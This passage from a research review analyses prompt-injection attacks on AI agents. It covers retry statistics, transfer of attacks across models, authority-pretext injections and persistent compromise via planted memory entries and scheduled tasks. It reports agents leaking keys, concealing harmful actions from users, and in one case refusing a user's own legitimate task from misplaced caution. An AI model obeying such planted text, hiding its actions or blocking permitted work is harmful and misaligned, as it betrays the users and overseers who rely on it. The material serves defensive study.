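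Claudius's two giveaways count as repeat victimisation if the victim is the deployment, but not if it is the model, because the second version of Claudius ran on a newer model. The staff had also seen the first version give in, so they may have learned from that even if the second version was no weaker.

An operator whose logs identify only individual sessions would miss repeats like this. British police had a similar problem in the 1990s, when their computers could treat "Smith Bros." and "Smith Brothers" at the same address as two different victims.

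## How much repeated success comes from retries and shared weaknesses?

An attacker can send another email if the first fails, or send a successful one to other agents. Compromises can therefore accumulate even though no agent has changed. Investigators need to know how many repeats to expect without a boost, in which the first compromise raises the risk of the next, before they attribute repeats to one.

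### The arithmetic of retrying

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the outcome of one attempt has no effect on the next. All *k* attempts then fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If *p* is 5%, at least one of 25 attempts succeeds 72% of the time. If instead half the agents are immune and attempts on the other half succeed 10% of the time, the average success rate is still 5%, but 25 attempts on each agent compromise 93% of the vulnerable half, which is only 46% of all agents.

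| Attempts per agent | Compromised at least once, if every agent has a 5% chance | Compromised at least once, if half are immune and half have a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 20% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 25 | 72% | 46% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

The second curve can't pass 50%, because no number of attempts will compromise an immune agent. Fixed differences between agents always lower the curve, since more of the successes fall on weak agents that have already been compromised, which doesn't add to the number of agents compromised. So if many attempts compromise far fewer agents than the formula predicts from the average success rate, some agents are probably much harder to compromise than others.

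The curve can also bend because real attempts are rarely independent. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts, and one who keeps sending nearly the same text will do worse.

Retries also produce repeat exploitation, even though neither example contains a boost. After 25 attempts, about 36% of the agents in each example have given in at least twice. Among agents that gave in at least once, 49% did so again in the first example and 79% in the second.

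### The US government's tests of January 2025

In January 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published an early test of retries in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The test used an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic has long since replaced, and an extended version of the *AgentDojo* benchmark. The injections gave the agent five harmful tasks. The mildest was to send an innocuous email to a stranger, and the most elaborate was to steal the user's largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom.

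Single attempts succeeded 57% of the time on average. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rate of at least one success rose to 80%. If every case had the same 57% risk per attempt, two attempts would have raised that rate to 82%, and 25 attempts would almost never have all failed. Instead, all 25 failed in about a fifth of the cases. Even with a 10% risk per attempt, that would happen only 7% of the time, so most of these cases must have been close to immune to the attacks.

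In another test, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on some of *AgentDojo*'s office tasks and tried them on others. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81%. The rate rose because the attackers were better informed, but a log of successes alone could make it look as if the agent had become much weaker.

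### Retries against recent models

Developers now publish figures for repeated attempts in system cards, the safety reports they release with new models. Anthropic and OpenAI both use a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, which takes injections from its public competitions and runs them against models that were not targets there. The scenarios cover coding, other tool use, and computer use, in which the agent reads a screen and controls the mouse and keyboard. The figures below, from Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, give the chance that at least one attempt in a scenario succeeds.

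| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Anthropic gives 9.2% after 15 attempts for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company in its comparison, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5.1 and Astra date from September 2026, and their developers have since released newer versions.

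These rates are only roughly comparable. Anthropic's results cover 1,804 attacks and OpenAI's cover 1,810. Gray Swan tested Astra with its safeguards on, but tested the Claude models without their protections against injection. It left on the filters that pass some risky requests to an older Claude model, and that model handled 23% of Fable 5.1's runs. Attacks succeeded about as often in those runs (one of 1,653) as in the others (four of 5,471).

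At such low rates, the curve is nearly straight whether or not the scenarios differ, so its shape is little help in telling whether they do. Fable 5's curve bends slightly, reaching 6.5% after 15 attempts, when it would have reached 8.6% if every scenario had the same 0.6% risk per attempt. The differences are clearer in the breakdown for Fable 5.1, where at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in 4.1% of computer-use cases, 0.3% of coding cases and none of the cases involving other tools.

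The choice of attacks also affects the result. When Anthropic released Opus 5, The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark. The Fable 5.1 card lists 4.8% for the same model, after a benchmark update that added 670 attacks and nine scenarios.

Besides this fixed set of attacks, Anthropic tests coding agents with Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models. Shade makes 200 attempts in each scenario. The table compares the number of scenarios in which Shade succeeded at least once with the number that the retry formula predicts if all 40 were equally vulnerable. "Probes" are a safeguard that checks tool results for injected instructions. All the models were set to reason before acting.

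| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken, predicted | Scenarios broken, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 40 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 with probes | 2.05% | 39 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 40 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 with probes | 0.39% | 22 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 18 of 40 | 7 of 40 |

The result in every row is well below the prediction. Nearly one attempt in ten succeeded against Fable 5.1, yet all 200 attempts failed in nine of the 40 scenarios. Every scenario used the same model, so the differences must come from the task, the surrounding material or where the attacker can plant text. Two companies running the same model could therefore face very different risks because they use it for different work.

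The attacker may account for some of the shortfall. If Shade's 200 attempts in a scenario resembled one another, they would tend to fail together, and a different attacker might break some of the nine. Fable 5.1 did better than any other model on the fixed benchmark, but Shade succeeded against it about thirty times as often as against Sonnet 5.

An older result for computer use shows the same pattern. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight would have been enough to reach 78.6%. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

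A low success rate can still matter if an attacker can keep trying. OpenAI reports that the success rate of its own automated attacks fell from 3.77% to 0.21% per attempt with Astra. If every attempt had a 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 330 attempts. But Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of the agent they are targeting, and that each attempt increases the chance of detection.

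### One model behind many agents

An attacker can avoid much of that risk by practising on another agent that runs the same model. This helps only if attacks that work on one agent tend to work on others.

Suppose an attacker tries different emails on 1,000 agents that run the same model, and the average success rate is 5%. If the outcomes are independent across agents, nearly every email will compromise between 36 and 64 of them. At the other extreme, one email in twenty might work on every agent and the rest on none. The average is the same, but an attacker who finds an email that works can use it to compromise all 1,000 agents. Criminologists would call the later compromises virtual repeats, because the targets are different but share a weakness.

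Anthropic describes something close to this second case when it warns that one email sent to a thousand inboxes compromises every agent that summarises it. That is too strong as a general rule, since the same model can respond differently to the same text. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has the best measurements of how far attacks carry over, based on one of Gray Swan's public competitions.

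The competition drew 464 people, who made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Participants did not know which model they were attacking. To succeed, they usually had to make the agent take a harmful action without revealing it in its final message to the user. Of all the attempts, 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main rounds had 37 scenarios, and participants succeeded at least once against Opus in 13 of them and against Gemini in all of them.

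The number of successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, but attempts may still have differed in their chance of success, because participants chose their own targets and could reuse what had worked. Against several models, the number of successes rose faster for a time. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants had found an effective approach and were reusing it.

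To measure this reuse, the researchers selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them again on all the models. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the attacks that had worked on a model worked on it again. Attempts against Opus 4.5 had originally succeeded 0.5% of the time on average, so knowing a text that had worked once raised an attacker's chances about a hundredfold. The model kept nothing from the first attack, so a change in the model can't explain the rise. A study of repeat exploitation could therefore show a large but spurious increase in attack success if it let attackers reuse successful texts on compromised agents but not on the uncompromised copies.

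Attacks also worked across models, but those that beat a weak model rarely worked on much more robust ones. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never succeeded against Opus and succeeded only 1% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they worked 25% to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models.

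Dziemian and colleagues infer that the attacks that beat the strongest models exploit a basic weakness in how language models follow instructions. A simpler reading is that only an unusually strong attack gets past Opus, and such an attack will also do well against weaker models. Both explanations could be true, and under either one, using a different model from the last victim's won't reliably protect an operator. The exact rates are less certain, because 44 attacks is a small sample and participants may have adapted what worked on one model for use on others.

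The clearest evidence of a shared weakness comes from 63 nearly identical texts by one participant, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. They presented the conversation as a simulation and the planted text as its controls, which led models to treat the text as privileged system instructions. Another participant's texts were presented as formal documents that supposedly replaced the model's usual rules, and worked in eight scenarios and on five models. Both groups are authority pretexts. The competition had no matching versions without the false claim of authority, so its results can't show how much that claim contributed.

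If those 63 attacks had each hit a different company, investigators could have connected the incidents by comparing the texts.

A weakness that many agents share can also disappear from all of them when the developer replaces the model. The same attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Vulnerability also varies between developers' models, and NIST found DeepSeek's more vulnerable to hijacking than the leading American ones.

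The competition made attacks easier than they would be in practice. The organisers had asked developers to turn off additional filters, and participants could see the conversation up to the point of the injection and knew which action they had to cause. CAISI's earlier tests suggest that attackers may not need all of this information. Attacks its team had developed on office tasks also worked in *AgentDojo*'s travel, banking and Slack environments.

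### What field reports can count

Outside the laboratory, Google scanned the web for planted injections in April 2026, and in July the security company Zscaler described injection campaigns that sought payments. Such evidence consists of counts of planted texts or detections, so it shows that attackers are trying, but not how many agents read the texts, how many obeyed, or whether any were compromised again.

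We can't infer the number of victims from the number of texts. A single page might compromise hundreds of agents or none, and one person might have posted a hundred copies of the same text. Repeated detections at one company could mean that its agent is vulnerable, reads more of the web than other agents do, or is better monitored.

Victims may also not know that anything has happened. In the Gray Swan competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in roughly half of those cases, its final message passed the test for concealment. For Opus 4.5, which took the action far less often, the share was about a quarter. An agent's own summary is therefore an unreliable record of whether anyone has exploited it. These figures don't measure how often a compromise would go unnoticed in ordinary use, because participants were trying to hide their attacks.

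To measure a repeat-victimisation rate, investigators would need to follow the same deployments over a set period and record every attack that reached them, including the failures. They would also need to use tool logs to check what each agent did, and note which attacks reused the text of an earlier one and when operators changed the model or the instructions.

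## Does giving in once make an agent easier to exploit again?

Retries, reused texts and shared weaknesses can all produce repeated compromises without any change in the agent. No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether one compromise makes another more likely, by trying the same new attack on a compromised agent and on an untouched copy.

Several experiments come close to testing this, and they show that a record of harmful actions leads some models to keep acting harmfully. But when researchers ran two different attacks in sequence, success with one did not clearly make the other more likely to work. The largest change was that two models stopped falling for one attack after they had faced a more blatant one.

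### Precedent and wariness

If a model's weights are fixed, a first attack can affect a second only through the open conversation or stored files. An agent's past action can act as a precedent if it appears there, because a language model continues the text it is given. An agent that has paid one unverified invoice, for instance, has an example of doing so in its conversation. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found a simple form of this in small models. After a failed tool call appeared in a model's context, repeating it was the most likely next step on a large fraction of the test items, though it had not been the most likely step on any of them before the failure. The correct call, which usually differed by a single detail, also became more likely, but by less.

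Permission given in earlier tasks can have a similar effect. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), agents read notes from earlier, harmless coding tasks in which a user had, for example, asked the agent to stop seeking confirmation. The rate of unsafe actions rose from under 1% to 66–81% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to 35–58% for Claude Opus 4.7. The notes had as large an effect in everyday tasks as in coding. Raw transcripts of the earlier tasks also had an effect, usually a smaller one.

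An agent that detects an attack could instead become harder to exploit, because its refusal stays in the conversation or it writes a warning into its files. Jordan cites a study in which attacks succeeded 54.7% of the time overall but 6.6% in conversations that began with a refusal. The gap may exist only because the model would have refused the requests in those conversations anyway. Jordan also cites an experiment in which attacks succeeded less often when researchers inserted invented refusals into the conversation, which is better evidence that the refusal itself protects the agent.

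### Assigned and observed outcomes

Researchers can choose which agents to attack but not which ones give in, so the agents that give in may already have been easier to exploit.

One solution is to randomly assign agents a first outcome by writing it into their records, so that each agent inherits an action it never took. Another is to run identical copies of one agent on the same input. Whether a copy gives in then depends only on the randomness in how the model picks its words, so any later difference must come from what the first response left behind.

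### Harmful histories written by researchers

In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave 17 models 100 short scenarios in which three harmful steps had already been taken. In one scenario, a student had bought and used a leaked exam paper. For each scenario, the model chose the next step from two safe and two harmful options.

With neutral instructions, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never chose a harmful step. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose one in 76% of scenarios, and in 47% when the options appeared in a different order. The neutral condition had no version with a harmless history, so it is unclear how much of Gemini's rate was due to the history.

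Rodríguez Salgado varied the history after adding a sentence to the instructions telling the model to stay consistent with its past strategy. After three safe steps, no model chose a harmful step more than 8% of the time. After three harmful steps, Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 chose another harmful step 91% to 98% of the time. One harmful step raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate from 4% to 100%, while GPT-5.5 stayed at 3% or below until there were two. For the most resistant models, then, a harmful history was dangerous only when combined with an instruction to follow it. The models had their reasoning turned off and picked from a list, so they might behave differently as working agents.

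In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Wu, Ying and colleagues used a modified model with weakened safeguards to write the beginnings of harmful tasks, including reasoning and a pending action. They gave these to other agents that could take actions, presented them as the agents' own work so far, and told the agents to continue. Across four models and 20 scenarios, the agents did harm in 40% to 95% of cases, compared with 0% to 5% on normal tasks.

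A comparison with direct requests for the same harm is more informative because the goal, tools and starting conditions stay the same. Presenting the harm as work in progress raised the rate by 5 to 45 percentage points, depending on the model. This assigned precedent had an effect, but the agents were finishing a harmful task already under way, so the experiment doesn't show whether a new attack would also have been more likely to succeed.

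### The same attack twice

Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, tested two commercial coding agents over successive sessions. They ran Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The workspace belonged to a fictional software engineer and included files that told the agent how to work. The researchers planted harmful instructions with three different goals in these files:

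- exposing the user's private login key through code added to new programs, supposedly for a licence audit
- installing an outdated software package with known security flaws
- recommending a particular credit card in answers about money

In the first session, the user gave the agent an ordinary task, such as writing a search algorithm. The second session involved no attack, and the third repeated the first with a similar task. Changes to the workspace carried over from each session to the next. The researchers ran every sequence ten times.

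The table shows how often each attack succeeded in the last session, grouped by the attack the agent faced in the first session. For comparison, the "Faced first" column averages four sets of ten trials in which the agent had not faced an earlier attack.

| Attack and model | Faced first | After key attack | After package attack | After card attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, Haiku 4.5 | 70% | 100% | 60% | 30% |
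| Key, Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Key, GPT-5.2 | 20% | 0% | 30% | 10% |
| Key, GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Package, Haiku 4.5 | 90% | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Package, Opus 4.7 | 78% | 0% | 90% | 70% |
| Package, GPT-5.2 | 3% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Package, GPT-5.5 | 63% | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| Card, Haiku 4.5 | 8% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Card, Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Card, GPT-5.2 | 43% | 40% | 60% | 20% |
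| Card, GPT-5.5 | 98% | 90% | 100% | 90% |

When the same attack occurred twice, the planted instruction had stayed in its file. A second success in that case is a persistent compromise rather than a repeat exploitation, but it could still show that complying once made the agent more likely to comply again.

The best candidate for such an effect is Haiku 4.5, which exposed the key in 60% of first sessions and 100% of last ones in the repeated runs. Gadgil and colleagues attribute the rise to Haiku finding the key-reading code it had written earlier and becoming less suspicious. This explanation doesn't fit the results well. The first attack failed in four of the ten sequences, but the last attack succeeded in all ten, so Haiku gave in as often after resisting as after giving in. In those four sequences it should have had no earlier code to find, unless some of the failed runs also left the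 code behind. The last session also used a slightly different programming task, and a rise from six to ten successes in ten trials could be chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.09).

Some attacks succeeded less often for reasons other than better resistance by the agent. The package attack's success rate dropped from 80% to 10% against both Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 because the package the attacker wanted was already installed, and the agent had no reason to install it again. The key attack's success rate fell from 30% to 0% against GPT-5.2, but by the end of the sequence GPT-5.2 had deleted the planted instruction from the file in all ten trials, so the attack could no longer succeed.

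Opus 4.7 never exposed the key in either session. Its rate for the package attack rose from 70% to 90%, which is within the range of its first-session results.

### Two different attacks in sequence

The sequences with two different attacks are closer to repeat exploitation. If giving in to one attack made an agent generally easier to exploit, the second attack should have succeeded more often after the first one worked, but none clearly did. The package attack succeeded against Haiku 4.5 in 80% of first sessions, and the agent then exposed the key in 60% of trials, compared with 70% when it faced the key attack first. GPT-5.5 recommended the credit card in 90% of first sessions, then installed the package in 30% of trials, down from an average of 63%.

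The order of the attacks mattered most for the package attack. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 often installed the package when they faced that attack first, but never did after facing the key attack, which they had always resisted. For each model, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

Gadgil and colleagues suggest that refusing the key attack may have made the models more suspicious of any planted text. If so, that suspicion didn't protect them against every later attack. GPT-5.5 still recommended the credit card 90% of the time after refusing to expose the key. Opus 4.7 also rejected the credit card instruction every time, and called it an injection in one response, but then installed the package in 70% of trials.

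Another explanation is that the agents were reacting to what was in their files. Opus 4.7 left the key instruction in place, so in the last session it could read a blatant attack alongside the subtler one about the package. That could have made it cautious even if the first session had never happened. GPT-5.5 usually deleted the key instruction when it faced that attack twice, and once replaced it with a rule against exposing secrets. Such a rule would keep it wary in the next session. Planting both attacks in a single session would help distinguish these explanations.

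Most of the smaller differences in the table mean little because each cell has only ten trials. GPT-5.5's rate for the package attack ranged from 40% to 80% across four sets of first sessions that should have been identical. The researchers placed the instructions directly in files the agents trusted, because early attempts to get the agents to write such text into their own files did not readily work. The results therefore apply to agents whose instructions an attacker has already altered, which gives the attacker a better starting point than an email from a stranger would.

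### Resisting a manager twice

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) studied what happens when an employee presses a chatbot twice. Twelve models played a purchasing assistant that recommended a supplier of printer toner. Its instructions mentioned an environmental regulation, and the suppliers certified under it charged nearly twice as much as the others. The assistant could only make recommendations, so no purchase took place.

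In the runs below, the assistant also had standing instructions to obey the law whatever users asked. Some employees opened with just the request, while others added that their manager had approved an uncertified supplier. If the assistant recommended a certified one anyway, the employee replied that the manager wanted the cheapest option. The table shows how often the assistant still recommended a certified supplier after that reply.

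| Model | Small fine, no earlier claim | Small fine, resisted earlier claim | No fine, no earlier claim | No fine, resisted earlier claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 25% | 95% | 89% | 83% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 46% | 80% | 79% | 96% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 31% | 67% | 89% | 90% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 13% | 28% | 35% | 62% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 50% | 0% | 40% | not reported |

When the instructions mentioned a small fine that was unlikely to be imposed, four of these models held out more often if they had already resisted the manager once. DeepSeek V3.2's rate of holding out rose from 25% to 95%. Okamoto and colleagues conclude that models are more likely to keep a position once they have committed to it.

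The employee's opening message was assigned, but the assistant's response to it was only observed. The pressure could therefore have removed conversations in which the assistant was more likely to give in, leaving the more resistant ones to be counted. That can't explain much of DeepSeek's rise, because it resisted the manager's claim in 92% of first turns. Even if all the excluded conversations had failed, its resistance rate would still have been about 87%.

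The effect is less general than it appears from the 95%. With no fine mentioned, DeepSeek held out slightly less often after resisting the earlier claim. After resisting a different kind of pressure, an appeal to a tight budget, it held out against the manager 14% of the time, compared with 25% when there was no earlier pressure. DeepSeek may have learned from its first answer how to reply to one particular demand that was then repeated almost unchanged. GLM 4.7 Flash showed the opposite effect, but its 0% comes from about six conversations.

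Violations could also persist. Okamoto and colleagues report that when an employee asked the assistant to double-check, Kimi K2.5 corrected 62% of the violations it had committed without pressure but only 20% of those that followed an appeal to save money. However, only the runs behind the 20% included the standing instruction to obey the law. With the instruction in both, the correction rate falls from 50% to 20%. The 20% also rests on six conversations at most, so one different answer would change it by nearly 20 percentage points.

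The same request to double-check gives a better test of precedent, because the assistant received it after both lawful and unlawful recommendations. With a small fine and no standing instruction, MiniMax M2.7 ended with a lawful choice 90% of the time if its first choice had been lawful, and never if it had been unlawful. For DeepSeek, the figures were 100% and 16%. Each comparison involves one model and nearly identical input, apart from the shuffled order of the suppliers, so the first choice was largely random. The samples are small, but they suggest that the model's first answer strongly influenced its next one. However, the follow-up concerned the same purchase, so it didn't test whether making a bad recommendation leaves a model more likely to fall for a new attack.

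### Asking for less after a refusal

In Jordan's door-in-the-face study, a model is meant to refuse a large request and then receives a smaller one. The study assigned the opening of every conversation and counted all of them, including those in which the model did not refuse. It is useful here because it had two control conditions. One opened with a harmless factual question, and the other with a large request on an unrelated topic, which the models usually refused. The table shows how often six of the nine models then granted the same small request for a negative opinion.

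| Model | No earlier turn | After a harmless question | After an unrelated large request | After a related large request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29% | 11% | 44% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20% | 5% | 14% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 14% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 41% | 35% | 43% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46% | 12% | 33% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 2% |

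Haiku 4.5 almost never granted the small request after an unrelated large one, but asking a harmless question beforehand had the same effect, so the earlier refusal can't explain the result. The same is true of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus 5, by contrast, became more willing after refusing something unrelated. None of the 5,400 replies that followed a related large request mentioned a persuasion tactic, so there is no sign that the models recognised the tactic.

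All nine models complied more after a related large request than after an unrelated one, though the difference was clear in only seven. Jordan attributes this to a model's tendency to stay consistent with its own refusal. A model that has declined to rank a whole industry as objective fact can still offer a single opinion without contradicting that refusal.

The study also shows that comparing conversations by their first outcome can mislead. Opus 5 granted the small request 42% of the time when it had clearly refused the large one, and at least 97% of the time in the other conversations, where it had often answered part of the large request. This more than twofold difference may not be due to giving in once, because the conversations covered different questions and Opus 5 may have found some of them easier to answer from the start. In some cases, its partial answer had also already supplied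 much of what the small request asked for.

In the commitment experiment by Meincke and colleagues, models complied more often after granting a related request. This is stronger evidence for precedent because the researchers assigned the earlier turn. Jordan calculates that commitment raised compliance by 33 points on GPT-5 mini, while a refusal followed by a smaller request raised it by a statistically insignificant 5 points on the same version of the model. Neither experiment gave the model tools.

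Jordan repeated the test on requests closer to what an attacker would want. These were requests that the models had sometimes refused in public benchmarks, and most asked for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send. No model became significantly more compliant after refusing a larger version of the request.

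## How does one successful injection affect later sessions?

Unlike repeat exploitation, a persistent compromise needs only one attack, because text that the agent stored does harm again in later sessions. If an agent sends payroll data to a stranger 48 times in one day, investigators reading its log may count 48 attacks, even though a single email caused every transfer.

### How a stranger's words become the agent's own notes

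Personal agents such as OpenClaw, a self-hosted assistant, keep two kinds of persistent state that can carry an instruction into later sessions. One is a memory file, where the agent notes facts and preferences. The surrounding program typically adds this file to the system message at the start of each session. The other is a list of scheduled tasks. The program prompts the agent at regular intervals to read the list and carry out the tasks on it.

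Shapira and colleagues report that OpenClaw starts a background run every 30 minutes by default, or every hour for some users of Anthropic's models. If the agent replies that nothing needs attention, the user sees no message. According to *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026), the chat window doesn't show the tool calls from these runs either.

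An email from a stranger first reaches the agent as tool output, which has no authority by default. If the agent copies a sentence from the email into its memory file, the program will put that sentence in the next session's system message. The role label, which would have contradicted the attacker's claim to speak for the system, now supports it. Unless the agent noted the source, nothing shows that the sentence came from an email. The attacker no longer has to impersonate anyone, because the stored text has the same authority as the agent's own notes.

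When the agent opens its list of scheduled tasks, the list comes back as tool output. But the wake-up message has already instructed the agent to carry out whatever is on the list, which gives the list authority, just as a user's request can give authority to a README file.

### Planting and triggering

*After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens using CarryoverBench, a benchmark of 101 attack tasks in 12 everyday settings such as banking, email and travel booking. The attacker aims to cause immediate harm in 35 of them, to create a scheduled task in 30 and to add an entry to the memory file in 36. The attacker can act only by planting text in material that the agent reads.

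The researchers ran the agents in Nanobot, a small open-source program similar to OpenClaw. After the first session, they started a fresh agent five times with the same stored files. To test scheduled tasks, they woke the agent with the standard message. To test memory entries, they gave it a follow-up request from the user that didn't mention the memory file. They used fixed rules rather than another language model to determine whether the agent had stored the instruction (planting) and whether it later acted on it (triggering).

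A delayed attack needs both stages to succeed:

P(success) = P(plant) × P(trigger given plant).

GLM-5, for example, stored 9 of the 36 memory instructions (25%) and acted on 4 of those 9 (44%) in at least one follow-up round, so 11% of the attacks succeeded. The formula doesn't require the two stages to be independent, because the second probability covers only attacks that passed the first stage.

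Each share in the table is out of all attacks of that type, including those the agent never stored. The "triggered" columns show the lowest and highest rates over the five rounds.

| Model | Immediate harm | Scheduled task planted | Scheduled task triggered | Memory planted | Memory triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.9% | 3.3% | 0–3.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.9% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 22.2% | 16.7–22.2% |
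| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.0% | 60.0% | 50.0–56.7% | 47.2% | 30.6–36.1% |
| GLM-5 | 34.3% | 40.0% | 33.3–36.7% | 25.0% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 57.1% | 93.3% | 70.0–76.7% | 66.7% | 38.9–47.2% |

The models differed most at the planting stage. In one task, an email that seemed to come from a colleague asked the agent to add a recurring task to its list. GLM-5 added the task, while GPT-5.4 reported the request to the user and explained that it would not set up an automatic task based on an email alone.

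Once an agent had stored an instruction, it usually acted on it. Every model carried out at least 89% of its planted scheduled tasks in one or more rounds, and every model except GLM-5 acted on at least 79% of its planted memories. But these rates cover only instructions that the model had already accepted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 planted three scheduled tasks and GPT-5.4 planted one, so their 100% rates are weak evidence of how they would treat an instruction that they would have refused to store but later found in storage.

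Xu, Wang and colleagues found no steady decay over the five rounds. For scheduled tasks, three models triggered slightly less often in the last round than in the first, by at most two tasks out of 30. Stable rates are to be expected, since the files stayed the same and each fresh agent received nearly identical input. Five half-hourly wake-ups would also cover only a few hours of real use.

### What one planted task can do in a day

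Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows why a low planting rate can be misleading. Attacks aimed at immediate harm succeeded against it 22.9% of the time, while only 10% of attempts to plant a scheduled task did. But an agent that wakes every half hour wakes 48 times a day. If a planted task fires every time, as all three of Claude's did in the test, one attempt leads to an expected

0.10 × 48 = 4.8

harmful runs a day. An attempt at immediate harm leads to an expected 0.23 harmful actions in total.

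The average combines the nine attempts in ten that do nothing with the one in ten that causes 48 harmful runs a day. It is also imprecise, because with three successes in 30 attempts, the true planting rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%, which gives an average of between 1 and 13 runs a day. Waking the agent hourly would halve these run counts.

The calculation also assumes that nobody notices. One planted task made the agent email a colleague a link to the attacker's website, and 48 such emails in a day would probably attract attention. A task that quietly copies new financial records to an outsider could run for much longer.

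### When a stored memory comes into play

The effect of a planted memory depends on what the user asks for next. Xu, Wang and colleagues tested this with GLM-5 and Qwen3. When the user repeated or reworded the original request, the agents acted on between 54% and 83% of the planted instructions. When the user made a different request, whether in the same area or unrelated, the agents acted on none of the 34 planted instructions. The main results used follow-up requests close to the original task, so they overstate how often a planted memory would cause harm in ordinary use.

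GLM-5's low triggering rate for memories doesn't mean it recognised the false ones. In one case, it had stored an instruction to send copies of the user's social media posts to an outside address. When the user next asked it to publish some posts, it published nothing and said it couldn't post, although it had done so in the earlier session. Xu, Wang and colleagues attribute this to caution about unfamiliar addresses. That caution also blocked the user's own task, and it might not have stopped the model from sending copies to an address that looked familiar.

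### Official wording at the planting stage

A false claim of authority should matter most before the agent has stored the text, when the attacker still has to persuade it. In a side experiment with a travel-booking task, Xu, Wang and colleagues framed the same planted instruction in eight ways, including a polite request, a citation of an official directive and a false record that the user had agreed.

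Across the five models, agents stored the instruction 70% of the time when it was presented as a required step in the booking, the most successful framing, and 55% of the time with the least successful framings, which included the polite request. The official directive therefore beat the polite request by at most 15 percentage points, or three of 20 trials. The rate varied far more by model, from about 13% for GPT-5.4 to 94% for Qwen3. The test is too small to rule out an effect of authority, but agents were again easiest to mislead when the instruction seemed to be part of their task.

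### Three defences that rely on text

Xu, Wang and colleagues then tried three defences on three of the models. In the first, they added safety principles to the agent's instructions, such as not changing stored files unless the user asked. In the second, they told the agent it could review, edit or delete its stored notes. In the third, they labelled stored text as untrusted data.

The table gives results for the first and third defences, out of 66 delayed attacks on each model.

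| Model | No defence | Safety principles | Untrusted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 planted, 11 triggered | 0 planted | 2 planted, 2 triggered |
| GLM-5 | 21 planted, 16 triggered | 2 planted, 1 triggered | 14 planted, 8 triggered |
| Qwen3-235B | 52 planted, 44 triggered | 59 planted, 51 triggered | 37 planted, 32 triggered |

The principles almost eliminated planting for Claude and GLM-5, but Qwen3 planted more attacks with them than without. They also lowered Claude's score on legitimate tasks from 87.9% to 78.6%. Neither defence did much to stop agents from acting on what they had already stored. GLM-5 acted on stored attacks less often with the label, but the researchers saw a similar change when they reran the test without it.

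Something other than the label may explain part of the drop in planting. The software added the label only to files that already had content, and the files started with only headings, so agents would not normally have seen it when they decided whether to store the attacker's text.

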